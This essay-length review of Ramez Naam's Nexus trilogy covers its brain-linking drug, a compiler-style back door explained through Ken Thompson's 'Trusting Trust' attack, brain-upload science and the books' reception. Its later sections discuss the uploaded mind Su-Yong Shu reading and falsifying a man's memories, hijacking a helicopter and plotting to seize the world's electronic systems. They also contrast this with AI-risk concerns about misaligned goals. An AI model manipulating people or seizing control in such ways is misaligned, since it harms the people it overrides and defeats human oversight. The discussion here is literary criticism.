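# Ramez Naam's Nexus trilogy: linked minds, posthumans and an uploaded superintelligence

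## The author, the drug and the fight over who may use it

The Nexus trilogy, by the American technologist Ramez Naam, consists of the science-fiction thrillers *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015). The story begins in 2040, when an illegal drug called Nexus lets people connect their brains by radio and share thoughts and feelings. Much of the plot concerns who may use it. The United States government wants to eradicate the drug, a group of young scientists in California improves it and gives it away, and several people want to use it to control everyone else. A second storyline, which becomes prominent in the last book, follows Su-Yong Shu, a Chinese neuroscientist whose mind runs on a computer.

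Naam came to the United States from Egypt at the age of three and later spent thirteen years at Microsoft, leading teams that worked on email, web browsing, search and artificial intelligence, according to the biography on StoryBundle's *Nexus* page. He was still an engineer there in March 2005, when his first book, *More Than Human*, appeared. It is a nonfiction tour of research on gene therapy, longer life and brain implants, and Kirkus Reviews wrote that Naam "makes no attempt to mask his enthusiasm". He concluded that individuals and families should decide for themselves whether to alter their bodies and minds. According to a *Los Angeles Times* review reproduced on his website, Naam argued that a ban would restrict people's freedom and push the supply abroad or underground while leaving the demand in place. He also argued that scientists cannot draw a clear line between healing and enhancing,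 so a ban on enhancing would cripple healing, and that the wish to improve oneself is a basic part of being human.

The reviewer was only partly convinced, pointing out that the failures of drug policy will not sway anyone who objects to enhancement on moral or religious grounds. The reviewer also treated brain technology as a separate case, because sharing thoughts directly would blur the boundary between people in a way that a longer life would not.

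In Terribleminds' *Ten Questions About Crux by Ramez Naam* (2013), Naam traced *Nexus* to his research on neural prosthetics, implants that restore sight, hearing or movement. He had noticed that an implant that could send video into a blind person's brain could probably also send imagined pictures out of it, and for fun he made the fictional version a street drug. Angry Robot published *Nexus* as an ebook on 18 December 2012 and in print in Britain on 3 January 2013. *Crux* followed on 27 August 2013. Penguin Random House's page for *Apex*, the last book, dates its first editions to 5 and 12 May 2015.

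### How Nexus works

A user takes Nexus by drinking a small vial of silvery fluid. Molecular machines in the fluid cross from the blood into the brain and coat the neurons. The user hallucinates during a calibration phase, while the machines map how the neurons connect. When the hallucinations stop, the user begins to sense the thoughts and feelings of anyone nearby who has also taken the drug. The astrophysicist Adam Frank describes this sequence in Michigan Public's essay on *Nexus*. The link works in both directions because the machines can influence neurons as well as monitor them.

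The street form of the drug wears off and reaches only a short distance, although users can boost the signal with repeaters and carry it over the internet. The link's effect on people depends heavily on whom they link with. Buddhist monks in Thailand combine Nexus with meditation and reach a shared consciousness. Watson Cole, a former US Marine known as Wats, first encountered the drug as a prisoner of war, when his captors used it to force the memories of the war's victims into his head. Two years later he still dreams their lives, and he has come to believe that the same experience could change the world for the better.

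Three young neuroscientists in California, Kaden Lane (known as Kade), Rangan Shankari and Ilya Alexander, are the first to reverse-engineer Nexus. Their version, Nexus 5, stays in the brain permanently. They also build an operating system on top of it, which turns the coating of machines into a computer that a user can program from the inside. The Kurzweil Library's *Nexus continues in Crux by Ramez Naam* (2013) lists programs that adjust mood, sharpen thinking, overlay extra sensations on the world or fuse several minds into one. Some programs move the body, such as "Bruce Lee", which is meant to make its user a martial artist, though Strange Horizons notes that professional soldiers mostly beat Kade up when he uses it.

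The first chapter of *Nexus* shows this in detail. On 17 February 2040 Kade is at a party, testing a pirated dating program called Don Juan. A woman named Frances asks him a question. The software generates candidate replies and picks one, and the Nexus nodes attached to neurons in his speech centres fire. The signal runs to his motor cortex and on to his tongue, jaw, lips and diaphragm, and Kade hears himself give an answer he did not compose. Later a second program takes over his limbs, overloads the interface and sends him into convulsions. He has to repeat the command to halt several times before it works. Frances, who knows nothing about the software, walks out furious.

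Naam plays the scene as comedy, but it shows why the technology is dangerous. Software, or another person with the right access, can control a human body through Nexus 5. The scene is also the first of several times that Kade's friends try their invention on someone without their consent.

### The law and its enforcers

The Chandler Act, formally the Emerging Technological Threats Act of 2032, forbids nearly all of this in the United States. The Kurzweil Library likens it to a Patriot Act against human enhancement. A pamphlet in the novel, quoted by a reader in LibraryThing's *Ramez Naam Reviews*, calls the act the opening of a "War on Science" and predicts that it will turn out like the War on Drugs. The Emerging Risks Directorate (ERD), a branch of the Department of Homeland Security, hunts offenders and tries to stop technologies that might produce transhumans or posthumans. Transhumans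 are people enhanced beyond the normal human range, and posthumans are so far beyond it that they count as something new.

In Naam's imagined world, Nexus is banned because people have already abused such technology terribly. "It's illegal for a reason," he told Terribleminds. Samantha Cataranes, or Sam, the ERD agent who comes to Kade's party under a false identity, has been briefed on trusted friends who murder religious leaders, politicians who suddenly reverse their views, and companies of soldiers who never question an order. The ERD traces all of it to a coercion technology from Beijing. Sam also has personal reasons to support the ban. When she was a child, a sect used mind-control drugs to force its members into submission, and her whole family died. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Nexus* credits her superior, Warren Becker, with sincerely believing that his work keeps the world safe for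 his daughters.

The governments that ban enhancement for civilians use it in their own forces. American and Chinese forces include people with superhuman muscles and bones hardened with graphene, a very strong form of carbon. China has also bred a corps of cloned soldiers. Sam is enhanced too, and for her mission with Kade the ERD makes her accept Nexus 5 permanently, over her objections.

That mission begins when Kade's group invites Sam to join a test. Once the drug links her to the others, they discover who she is, and Kade uses Nexus to knock her unconscious. The ERD rounds up everyone in the group except Wats and offers to keep Kade's friends out of prison if he spies on Su-Yong Shu at a neuroscience conference in Bangkok. He also has to hand over Nexus 5. On the flight to fetch it, he and Rangan give the code a back door, a hidden way in that bypasses the user's permissions.

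In Bangkok, Kade meets people who want to recruit him and others who want to kill him. Shu asks him to join the posthuman side of a coming war. Ilya reminds him by phone that a technology in the hands of an elite is dangerous, and a monk, Professor Somdet Phra Ananda, tells him that knowledge must be shared. The ERD uses Nexus 5 to turn a Thai student, Narong, into a gunman targeting a drug dealer, then sends soldiers into the building where the dealer and a party of Nexus users are. They kill most of the guests, including Mai, a girl born with Nexus in her brain. Sam, who has just let the drug open up her past, turns on her employers and flees with Kade to a monastery. After what the ERD has done, and with its helicopters on the way, Kade decides to send the instructions for Nexus 5 to the whole world.

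### The back door

Kade seems to disclose everything, publishing the design and the code for anyone to read, but the release still contains the back door. In his afterword to *Nexus*, Naam explains that it is based on a real trick that Ken Thompson, one of the inventors of the Unix operating system, devised.

Thompson (1984) explained the trick in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It depends on the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. Programmers build each new compiler with an older one, and information can pass from one to the next without appearing in any source file. Thompson's example is a symbol for the vertical tab character. The first time a programmer adds the symbol, the source has to give its numerical value, 11. Once a compiler with that value exists,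 the programmer can replace the number with the symbol, and every later compiler gets the 11 from the compiler that built it.

Thompson used the same inheritance to create a back door. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces again, using an old programming exercise, a program that prints its own text. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed the additions from the source. From then on, anyone who rebuilt the compiler from clean source got a compromised compiler, which put the back door into every login program it built. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

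Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the original code for the trick from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine. The code was surprisingly short, at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. From the same clean source, the uncompromised compiler produced a file of 10,724 bytes and the compromised one produced a file of 12,918 bytes.

Cox also corrects the history. Naam writes in his afterword that the back door was in every copy of Unix for several years, but Thompson says that "it never got out". He let one other group at Bell Labs take the compromised compiler, and that group noticed that it grew each time it compiled itself, and ended up with a clean one. Others have since used the idea. Lecture notes from NYU mention a worm, identified in 2009, that infected the compiler for the Delphi language and, through it, the programs that developers built.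 *Trusting Trust*, in thaliaarchi's notes, credits a defence to David A. Wheeler. A checker compiles the suspect compiler's source twice, once with the suspect and once with an unrelated compiler, then uses each result to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with anything, the final files match bit for bit.

Thompson's method undermines the usual argument for publishing code, which is that strangers can inspect it. Kade gives the technology to everyone, but users of Nexus 5 could read every line and still leave him a way into their heads. A programmer who improved the software would pass on the back door if the build went through the compromised compiler. Kade's friends Rangan and Ilya are the first to suffer for this. The government holds them and tortures them for the codes. Rangan breaks, but what he knows no longer works because Kade changed the code just before the release.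 Ilya, who fears that she will break too, ends her own life so that nobody can use the codes to enslave others.

### After the release

The National Security Agency fights the spread of the files for nearly thirty-one hours, then admits it cannot contain them abroad. New variants appear every hour. *Crux* begins six months later, when more than a million people use Nexus, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Crux* (2013).

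Many people who use Nexus benefit from it. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* review mentions people with autism or Alzheimer's disease who can reach the outside world through the link, parents who communicate with a child months before birth, and groups that merge into a single mind and solve problems no one member could. Sam finds a home at a Thai orphanage among children born with Nexus in their brains, for whom touching another mind is ordinary. Local people fear the children and attack the orphanage.

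Naam shows good and bad uses of Nexus side by side from the first pages. In an excerpt from the German edition on Lesejury, Kade is sharing the minds of musicians as they merge into one larger mind, when an alarm appears in his vision because his search programs have found coercion code running. Criminals use such code to steal, to rape, and to send people out to kill against their will. In one early scene, Kade uses the back door to enter the mind of a man named Bogdan and finds memories of thefts, a murder and a rape. He ties Bogdan's knowledge of programming, his idea of violence and his sexual arousal to nausea and pain, so that Bogdan can never do it again. Kade answers "I made this" when Bogdan demands to know what gives him the right.

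In the most spectacular abuse of Nexus, a terrorist group called the Posthuman Liberation Front takes over ordinary people and uses them as assassins and bombs. One of its victims fires at the American president and misses. Martin Holtzman, a government scientist with a secret Nexus habit, works out that the software made the man aim half a metre to the side, and that the Nexus came from Holtzman's own laboratory. The president had been losing his re-election campaign until the attack rescued it. The US government had secretly created the Front to frighten the public into accepting harsher measures.

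### Prohibition, open release and benevolent control

The case for the ban is stronger in these books than its enforcers' conduct suggests. Most laws let people act and punish any harm afterwards. That works badly when the harm is control of someone's will, because the victim cannot resist and may be made to carry out an attack. Delaying a ban is also dangerous. Macknik's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes a secret ERD risk assessment from the novel, in which the agency reasons that Nexus satisfies common human desires and seems harmless, so that once it reached the mainstream "the genie would prove very difficult to put back into the bottle". The ERD is right about this, since within months of the release people commit crimes that were impossible before, and no agency can recall the files.

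The plot makes the case against the ban by showing what governments do with it. The ERD uses the forbidden technology on a student, kills civilians at a party and holds prisoners without due process. The Liberation Front's secret origin within the state then removes much of the public reason for the crackdown. This is the weakest part of Naam's argument, because if the worst terrorists work for the state, the reader never has to decide what a free society should do about real terrorists with the same weapon. Bogdan's crimes are a better test of the argument because nobody staged them.

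Kade shares the fear of abuse behind the ban, but according to Reason's *Posthuman Page-Turner* review, he and his friends want everyone to have Nexus because governments could abuse it. A ban leaves coercion technology with armies and intelligence services, while people who might have used Nexus to treat a disease or learn to defend themselves go without. Naam clearly sympathizes with Kade's position. "The most important questions in technology are choice and access," he told The Kurzweil Library, adding that people benefit when they have both and that things go wrong when someone fights it.

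In Naam's own story, access to the drug does not always bring choice. Kade's release gives access to anyone who can follow the instructions, but the people whose minds Bogdan hijacks have no say in what happens to them, and the children born with the drug in their brains never chose to take it. Even the willing users have not fully consented, because no one has told them about the back door. *More Than Human* defended the right to change oneself, but that argument does not settle what to do about a device that lets one person change another. The inventors' conduct also weakens the case for self-regulation. The reviewer for Strange Horizons objects that they run human trials without oversight, as a kind of party, and turn their powers on Sam as soon as they catch her.

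A third answer is to let a good person hold the key. From thousands of miles away, Kade stops a rapist, Bogdan, in the middle of the crime, when no court was going to reach him. Kade doubts what he is doing, with good reason. He punishes Bogdan for overriding other people's minds by overriding Bogdan's, without trial or appeal, and having written the software gives him little right to that power.

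The billionaire philanthropist Shiva Prasad has fewer doubts. His foundation works among the poorest people in Asia, and he has seen the law fail them. When villagers in the Indian state of Bihar chained the gates of an orphanage and burned thirty-five children to death over a rumour of transhuman experiments, a judge dismissed the charges. A week later someone crucified and burned the villagers, the judge and the prosecutor. The public quietly assumed, with some approval, that the foundation had done it. Shiva now trains Nexus-born children to work together as a living supercomputer, and he wants Kade's back door so that he can steer governments and populations through environmental and humanitarian disasters. Mal Warwick on Books quotes a passage from *Crux* that gives the reasoning. Humanity is failing to solve its problems, but millions of linked minds could become a single intelligence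 able to manage the planet, "a god forced out of humanity". Warwick attributes the thought to Kade, though it fits Shiva's plan much better than anything Kade does.

If Shiva's facts are right, it is hard to argue against him on results alone. Someone with the back door could prevent a famine or a war, and refusing to use it would leave people to die. The objection in the plot is to the back door itself, because no user gave Shiva the key, none could take it back, and whoever steals it next might not share his aims. By the time Shiva finds him, Kade has a ten-million-dollar ERD bounty on his head, the CIA is hunting him, and one of his closest friends has died to protect the codes. Kade refuses to give them up, but Shiva gets them by tricking him during an escape attempt. Kade's bodyguard Feng, who is one of the cloned Chinese soldiers, joins Sam and a CIA officer in an armed rescue, and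 the plan ends only when Sam kills Shiva.

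## Su-Yong Shu, from uploaded scientist to superintelligence

Su-Yong Shu never gets the back door, but she turns out to be a greater danger than anyone who wants it. Kade meets her in *Nexus* at the Bangkok conference, where the ERD has sent him because it suspects her of murder and of using coercion technology. Over dinner she reaches into his mind. He tries to hide his mission with a mantra that rearranges his memories, but she reverses the effect and finds out who he is working for. Kade learns in turn that Shu is the first human upload, a copy of her brain that a computer runs as a living mind. The woman at dinner is a clone of her original body that she controls remotely. Shu then gives Kade false memories of the evening so that the ERD will not discover what they discussed.

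At the end of the book, ERD soldiers capture Kade and carry him off by helicopter. Shu takes control of the aircraft with her mind and turns it back to the monastery. A small ERD robot then shoots a neurotoxin at them both. Feng, Shu's driver and later Kade's bodyguard, saves Kade by cutting off his arm before the poison can spread. Shu's cloned body dies, but the upload keeps running in China.

### How the upload was made

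In the Kurzweil Library's account, molecular devices scanned Shu's brain as she lay dying, at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. They recorded a hundred billion neurons and the hundred trillion synapses connecting them. A cluster of quantum computers then ran a mathematical model of this network, and she woke up inside it, "angry, grieving, but alive".

Shu explains her survival with the phrase "pattern, not substrate". On this view, a brain is an information processor and a mind is the information it processes, so digital neurons that pass the same signals would produce the same mind. Naam agrees. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay on his website, he writes that minds are what brains do and that other materials could do the same. He sees nothing in neuroscience, computing or philosophy that rules it out. The principle does not specify how much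 of a brain's detail belongs to the pattern, which matters a great deal for what happens to Shu.

The cluster is almost certainly in Shanghai, though accounts differ. The Kurzweil Library puts it in a vault under Beijing, but the passage it quotes from the novel places it beneath Jiao Tong University. A description of *Nexus* on the website Upcarta mentions a secret lab beneath a top university in Shanghai, and Penguin Random House's *Nexus Arc* page sets the attempt to free Shu in Shanghai.

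### Captivity and escape

Without the clone, Shu has no body and no contact with anyone outside. In *Crux*, hardliners in the Chinese government keep the cluster isolated and force her to work on military programs. Her husband, Chen, brings her problems in cryptology and science. Her virtual surroundings start to collapse as her mind does, and the government nearly kills her by cutting the power.

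In his essay, Naam asks whether turning off a sentient AI would be murder, whether people may experiment on it, and whether it deserves privacy, freedom or a vote. He expected such questions to put off investors and universities. In the novels, Shu's captors act as if these questions were already settled.

Shu's daughter Ling, a genetically enhanced eight-year-old who is highly skilled with Nexus, tries to free her mother. When she fails, she blacks out much of Shanghai in frustration. In the epilogue, Shu breaks into Ling's brain through the Nexus in it and takes over her body. Reading the End (2014), a book blog, treats this scene as settling whether Shu is good or bad.

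### The Avatar and the war in Apex

Reading the End describes Shu herself moving into Ling. Rocky (2015), in *Apex Review*, instead describes an "Avatar" that is only a fragment of Shu's mind and seems to consist mostly of her hatred. The plot of *Apex* supports Rocky's version, because part of the Avatar's plan is to free the complete mind, which would make no sense if that mind had already escaped into Ling. A Goodreads reader who gave up at page 340 also mentions two versions of Shu who might fight each other.

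Ling can only watch while the Avatar uses her body and controls the minds of her father and many others. The Avatar wants to avenge Shu's imprisonment, free her and defeat humanity. According to the publisher, Angry Robot, the plan is to seize the planet's electronic systems and remake everything in Shu's image.

The Avatar pursues this largely by turning people against each other. In the United States, crowds who share their anger through Nexus fight riot police after a disputed presidential election. In China, hardliners stage a coup and then face an uprising, while India embraces Nexus in the hope of becoming the next superpower. One Goodreads reviewer says all of these players are "playing second fiddle" to the Avatar. Another compares the standoff between the powers to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, whatever the other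 does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Rocky calls the plan "all too human" because it exploits human failings. Reason describes the Avatar bringing two nuclear powers to the brink of war, which it can do because they already distrust each other.

The mind in the cluster is far stranger than its fragment. Miles Raymer's Goodreads review quotes a passage in which Shu perceives the quantum foam beneath space and time. She sees a new universe in every bubble, and her own face looking back from each one. In some she is dying in nuclear fire, and in one she is a goddess ruling a transformed world.

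Raymer also quotes the turning point, on page 552 of about 600. Kade connects Shu to the minds of Nexus users, thousands at first and then hundreds of thousands. Her software was built only to imitate how brains like theirs work, so they can correct the accumulated errors in the simulation that "had driven her insane over time". They also give her compassion and joy, because she needs to see some good in humanity before she goes to war with it. Civilization survives by what Warwick calls "a hair's breadth". At least one main character dies, and a reader on LibraryThing found the ending full of surprise and loss but also happy.

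### The essay at the back of Crux

Naam had described a fault like Shu's in "The Science of Crux", the essay that follows the second novel. The essay begins with an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer whose 147,456 processors simulated a network about as large as a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons joined by nearly 9 trillion synapses. The machine took 600 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Assuming that computers become 100 times faster every decade, Naam concluded that a machine able to run a human brain at full speed should be on the market by roughly 2035 to 2040, and that later machines would run it faster than real time.

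The arithmetic holds up. By Naam's figures, a human brain has about 62 times as many neurons as the simulation and 11 times as many synapses, and the program would also have to run 600 times faster. The computer would have to be about 6,700 times as powerful if the work grows with the number of synapses, or 37,500 times if it grows with the number of neurons. At 100-fold a decade, that takes 19 to 23 years. Counting from 2013, when *Crux* came out, the machine would arrive between 2032 and 2036, a few years earlier than Naam needed.

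Supercomputer speed has so far grown at almost exactly the rate he assumed, a thousandfold in fifteen years. The fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking of November 2009 performed 1.76 quadrillion calculations a second, and the fastest in November 2024 performed 1.74 quintillion.

Naam wrongly credits the simulation to "IBM's 'Blue Brain' project", though. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led Blue Brain from Lausanne, while a separate group at IBM under Dharmendra Modha ran the cat-sized simulation. The two projects are easy to confuse because both used IBM's Blue Gene computers. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* treats them separately, describing the mouse and cat simulations as "not even in the ballpark" of the real thing and criticizing Blue Brain for having no clear test of success.

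The mistake matters because IBM simulated a vast number of simple neurons, while Markram simulated far fewer in more detail. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, reports that Markram's machine performed 22.8 trillion operations a second, just enough to model one cubic millimetre of rat brain. A human brain is about 1.2 million times that volume. Scaled up in proportion, Markram's model would need some 27 quintillion operations a second, about sixteen times what the fastest machine of 2024 could do. It would need even more to run in real time if the original model ran slower than that. When computers will be powerful enough to simulate a human mind therefore depends on how much detail the simulation needs, which nobody knows.

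Naam gives several reasons to suspect that it requires more than the cat-sized simulation had. The simulated neurons add up their inputs and fire, but they lack the receptors on which serotonin, dopamine and most drugs act. He asks whether such a brain could take an antidepressant or get drunk on virtual wine. An amoeba is smaller and simpler than a human neuron, yet it hunts, remembers where it found food and chooses where to go, which suggests that it processes more information than a simulated neuron. The simulation also left out glial cells, which biologists once thought only supported neurons but which turn out to matter for thinking. It ignored electric fields too. A neuron's field can make a neighbour fire without a synapse between them, and the fields produced by the whole brain's activity also influence single neurons.

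Any of these omissions might be harmless. Naam points out that engineers simulate bridges accurately without modelling every molecule, and he firmly believes that uploading is possible. But he would rather someone else went first, because he thinks early uploads will quite likely have something missing or inaccurate, which might cause a mental deficit, a personality disorder or mental illness.

Naam still said so in a March 2017 interview with the podcaster Kent Bye. Researchers had just found that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, take a more active part in communication than scientists had thought. Naam said this finding alone might raise the computing needed to simulate a brain by a factor of 100. At the rate of growth he assumed, that would push his forecast back a decade, to 2045 or 2050.

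### Mapping a brain

Even a fast enough computer would need a detailed scan of a brain to simulate it. Naam wrote in 2013 that the best scanners that leave the brain intact could not resolve anything smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and he did not expect them to resolve single synapses within a century. Cutting the brain up reveals much finer detail. His friend Kenneth Hayworth had built a machine at Harvard that preserves tissue in plastic, shaves it into slices 30 nanometres thick and photographs them with an electron microscope, in pixels 5 nanometres wide. The images show individual synapses, but the procedure destroys the brain. At that resolution, one cubic millimetre of tissue yields about 1.3 quadrillion pixels, and a human brain would yield more than a million times as many.

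Naam avoids this difficulty in Shu's upload by inventing molecular devices that can record every connection from inside the skull. No such devices exist, and he told Bye in 2017 that he saw no way to upload anyone without slicing the brain very finely.

Brain mapping has improved since then, but it is still far from covering a human brain. In June 2025, Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* reported that scientists had mapped the entire brain of a fly and tiny portions of a mouse brain. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a person has 86 billion. The neuroscientist thought a complete human map might be possible in a few decades, but warned that a map alone would not accomplish much. Neurons constantly adjust how they work, so a simulation must also reproduce those changes.

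Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more hopeful. It describes new methods that let researchers trace connections with light microscopes, which are much simpler to use than electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit laboratory, has developed protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025, traces neurons and can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that speed, one copy would need 1.7 years for a cubic millimetre and about two million years for a human brain, but laboratories can shorten these times by running many copies at once.

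Some observers have become less optimistic about uploading. In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn points to Nectome, a company that first promised immortality through uploading and now studies memory. So the computer Naam imagines could well be built on schedule without an uploaded human brain to run on it.

### What makes Shu dangerous

Shu begins with human values because she was a human being. Captivity gives her reasons to hate her captors, and she has reason to act soon because she may be deleted. Raymer quotes a warning from *Apex* that anyone who enslaves and tortures posthumans will "create the war that none of us can win". He takes this to mean that humans can never safely act as jailers once posthumans exist, and he considers Naam's position ethical and prudent.

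Kinder treatment might have prevented Shu's revenge, but it would not necessarily have made her safe. Before anyone imprisons her, she reads Kade's mind without permission, falsifies his memories and recruits him for a war. Her human values already include loyalty to one side and a readiness to override other people.

Her captors also have a case for cutting her off from every network, because a mind that can seize a helicopter from another country is a threat. But isolation makes her far more hostile, and it fails anyway because her daughter can still reach her. Shutting her down for good would have removed the danger, but it would have meant killing someone who had, at that point, done far less harm than she did later.

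The cure on page 552 complicates the moral further by revealing a second cause of Shu's madness. Errors had built up in the simulation, and living brains could correct them. Isolation was therefore not only cruel but also cut off the contact that kept her software stable. An upload with the same fault might go mad even in the care of people who loved it, if they did not know it needed that contact. Kade's rescue provides both compassion and error correction, so readers cannot tell which of the two saved her.

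Many people who worry about AI fear something else, a system whose goals were wrong from the start. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) interviewed the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares in October about the "alien drives" that can emerge because developers grow these systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Introducing a September 2025 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Luisa Rodriguez wrote that nobody knows how to specify what values such minds will have. A system like that could be dangerous even if nobody mistreated it, because people could stand in the way of its goals, and good treatment would not change those goals. It would also have no earlier self with human values to restore, whereas Kade can appeal to the person Shu used to be.

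*Apex* is therefore a poor guide to that danger, and Naam did not write it as one. It makes a coherent case that a mind with familiar values can cause a catastrophe because of what people do to it. But it cannot show how likely this is, since Naam chose both Shu's breakdown and her recovery.

The story is more useful for judging a plan that relies on uploads being human. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The hope is that AI safety researchers could work faster as uploads. Shu's history suggests first checking whether a copy keeps the values of the original, since the Avatar inherits her anger and little else. It also suggests checking for loneliness, which could arise without any cruelty. To an upload running at 100 times normal speed, a colleague who took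 an hour to answer a question would seem to take about four days.

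## How technologists and critics received the books

Most reviewers, including hostile ones, found the trilogy's ideas interesting. They disagreed about the thriller Naam built around them and about how seriously to take the science. The first reviews were very good. Danaylov (2013) gathered several of them in *Ramez Naam on Nexus* for listeners of his podcast on the technological singularity. Booklist gave *Nexus* a starred review, Ars Technica called it "a lightning bolt of a novel", and the novelist Alastair Reynolds called it "a gripping piece of near-future speculation".

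### What the admirers valued

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, reviewed all three books for Boing Boing. In his review of *Apex*, he argues that science fiction is always allegorical but is at its best when it is also plausible futurism, and that Naam manages both. In his reading, people running a free, open operating system on their own brains set off a moral panic over terrorism, immorality and sex. He takes more seriously the books' fear that enhancement might make ordinary humans obsolete, including the children of people who refuse to be "neural interface beta-testers".

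The free software allegory doesn't quite fit, since Kade's system shipped with a back door. Doctorow also had reasons to be friendly. Naam (2014), in *Nominated for the Campbell, Clarke, Prometheus, and Kitschie!*, calls him a "huge booster" of the first two books, and the two men shared a prize later that year. Doctorow's description of Naam as a "bioscientist" makes the futurism sound better founded than it is, because Naam's career was in software.

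Stephen Macknik, a neuroscientist at SUNY Downstate Medical Center in Brooklyn, called *Nexus* "one of my favorite stories of all time" on his Scientific American blog. He liked *Crux* even more, and wrote that it combined "the very highest level of neuroscientific reality" with well-considered invention. His expertise gives his opinion some weight, but both reviews are short, and he doesn't explain in either one which parts of the science impressed him.

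Macknik thought *Crux* was about "how dumb it would be" to give such a device to creatures as flawed as human beings. A reviewer for the Kurzweil Library, a website founded by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, drew nearly the opposite lesson. The reviewer saw a conflict between people who want the freedom to experiment and people who want control, and especially enjoyed seeing "transhumanist hackers" as the good guys, fighting "the enemies of progress". The reviewer also reports that Naam thinks transhumanists put people off by making the future look weird, and that the public will accept a technology that satisfies widespread desires and does not seem threatening. The ERD's analysts reason the same way in their secret risk assessment of Nexus, but the prospect of public acceptance alarms them.

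Anders Monsen, a former editor of the Libertarian Futurist Society's quarterly, found the first novel "ambivalent". *Artificial intelligence, bioengineering, brain drugs, nanites, espionage, self-determination and mind control* (Monsen and Grossberg, 2020) reprints his 2013 review, in which he calls the government agents nasty and hypocritical but adds that many of Kade's friends share the politicians' belief that some people know what is best for others. Kara.Reviews likewise praises Naam for avoiding straw men, and describes Kade as trapped between an agency that wants to control Nexus and a scientist who would use it to launch a pre-emptive strike on humanity. This reading fits the text better than the Kurzweil Library's, because Naam complicates his hero by having Kade rewrite Bogdan's mind.

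The libertarian magazine Reason took a moral from *Apex*: "Treat posthumans as you would like to be treated. Or else." The last two words turn an ethical rule into practical advice. The plot follows the same logic, although Shu's faulty software was also to blame for what she did. Writing in *Book Rave*, the science-fiction novelist Linda Nagata (2015), who had written about posthumans herself, was more interested in whether anyone could prevent biohacking in a world of many billions of people. She added that few novels truly hold her interest and that this one did.

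### Doubts about the science

Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, recommended the trilogy as summer reading and called its world "thoroughly believable". But in his Michigan Public essay he remained "skeptical of how far and how fast" such technology would go, even after reading the science essays that Naam puts at the end of each book. He admitted, though, that there were many ways he could be wrong. His son had just shown him a story about pilots who raced drones using a brain-computer interface.

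Adam Roberts, a British science-fiction writer and critic, was much less patient. His Strange Horizons review points out that the publisher printed "This Will Happen" on the back of the paperback. In the novel, when someone asks one of the scientists how the nanotubes communicate by radio, the answer is "I dunno". Roberts says he would normally let this pass, but not in a book that makes so much of its rigour. He also asks what powers the machines and how a computing interface could take over another person's will. Naam was more modest than his publisher, saying in Recursor.tv's *Delving into the Sci Fi Future with Ramez Naam, part 2* that science fiction is "actually terrible at predicting the future", though it can illustrate some possibilities.

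Karen Burnham, an electromagnetics engineer who worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center and reviews science fiction, had a similar complaint. Naam's author biography calls him "a professional technologist", so she expected fiction grounded in current engineering. Instead, she wrote in Strange Horizons, "I got handwaved magical nanotech." According to Danaylov, Naam had run Apex Nanotechnologies, a company that worked on software for nanotechnology research, but Burnham's objection still stands. The later books strengthen it, because Shu's upload depends on even more capable devices.

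Macknik and Burnham could both be right, since they know about different parts of the invention. When Kade's software speaks for him at the party, the signal follows a realistic path through his brain to the muscles. But Naam doesn't answer the engineering question of how a machine small enough to sit on a neuron could get power and exchange radio signals with another person's brain.

### The lone inventor

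Burnham mainly argues that *Nexus* is an "Edisonade". The critic John Clute coined the word for a type of story, dating from the nineteenth century, in which a young American man invents something ingenious and uses it to save himself, his friends and his country from foreign oppressors. Kade fits the description, and Burnham sees no good reason for everything to depend on him. Scientists work in teams, and in Kade's team Rangan seems to be the better programmer. Ilya has her doctorate, while the two men are still students. Even so, the ERD, Shu and various drug dealers all compete for Kade, and he alone decides whether to release Nexus 5. Burnham credits Naam with updating the form by having his hero open up the mind instead of new land, and by making the oppressors American as well as Chinese.

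Her description of the first book is fair. *Crux* then explains why Kade is important: only he can use the back door, and his pursuers want it. He also rescues others less often, and they have to rescue him from Shiva. *Apex* partly returns to the old pattern when Kade connects Shu to the minds that heal her.

Burnham also objects to how Naam writes female characters. Ilya cannot follow her colleagues' code, which Burnham finds hard to believe because theoretical scientists spend much of their time programming simulations. Kade's female adviser gets two sentences and no name. Shu owes her achievements to having been engineered, and still needs Kade to carry out her plans. Sam was raped by members of a cult, a kind of backstory Burnham wishes writers would stop using. The later books address some of these objections. Sam leaves the ERD and acts for her own reasons, and Shu's story drives the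 whole of *Apex*. But Ilya dies in custody, Ling spends much of the last book unable to control her own body, and Shu again needs Kade in the end.

The later books answer the complaints about race only in part, too. In *Nexus*, Wats, who is black, gives his life to put Kade in a position to choose. Thailand is an exotic backdrop, and the only entirely good people are Buddhist monks with healing powers that Burnham calls "more or less magical". She sees in the Chinese threat traces of the "yellow peril", the old Western fear of an Asian conquest. In *Crux*, Feng becomes Kade's friend and the terrorists turn out to work for Washington. *Apex* includes a Chinese uprising against the hardliners. But the trilogy ends with a Chinese mind trying to seize the world, although Naam gives her better reasons than villains of that type usually had.

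Burnham's ethical objection is that *Nexus* does too little to examine its heroes' unregulated trials and their attack on Sam. The later books address this objection better than they address the others. In *Crux*, Kade has to face the crimes that his release of the Nexus drug made possible, and he doubts that he should have the power he uses to stop them.

### Plot and prose

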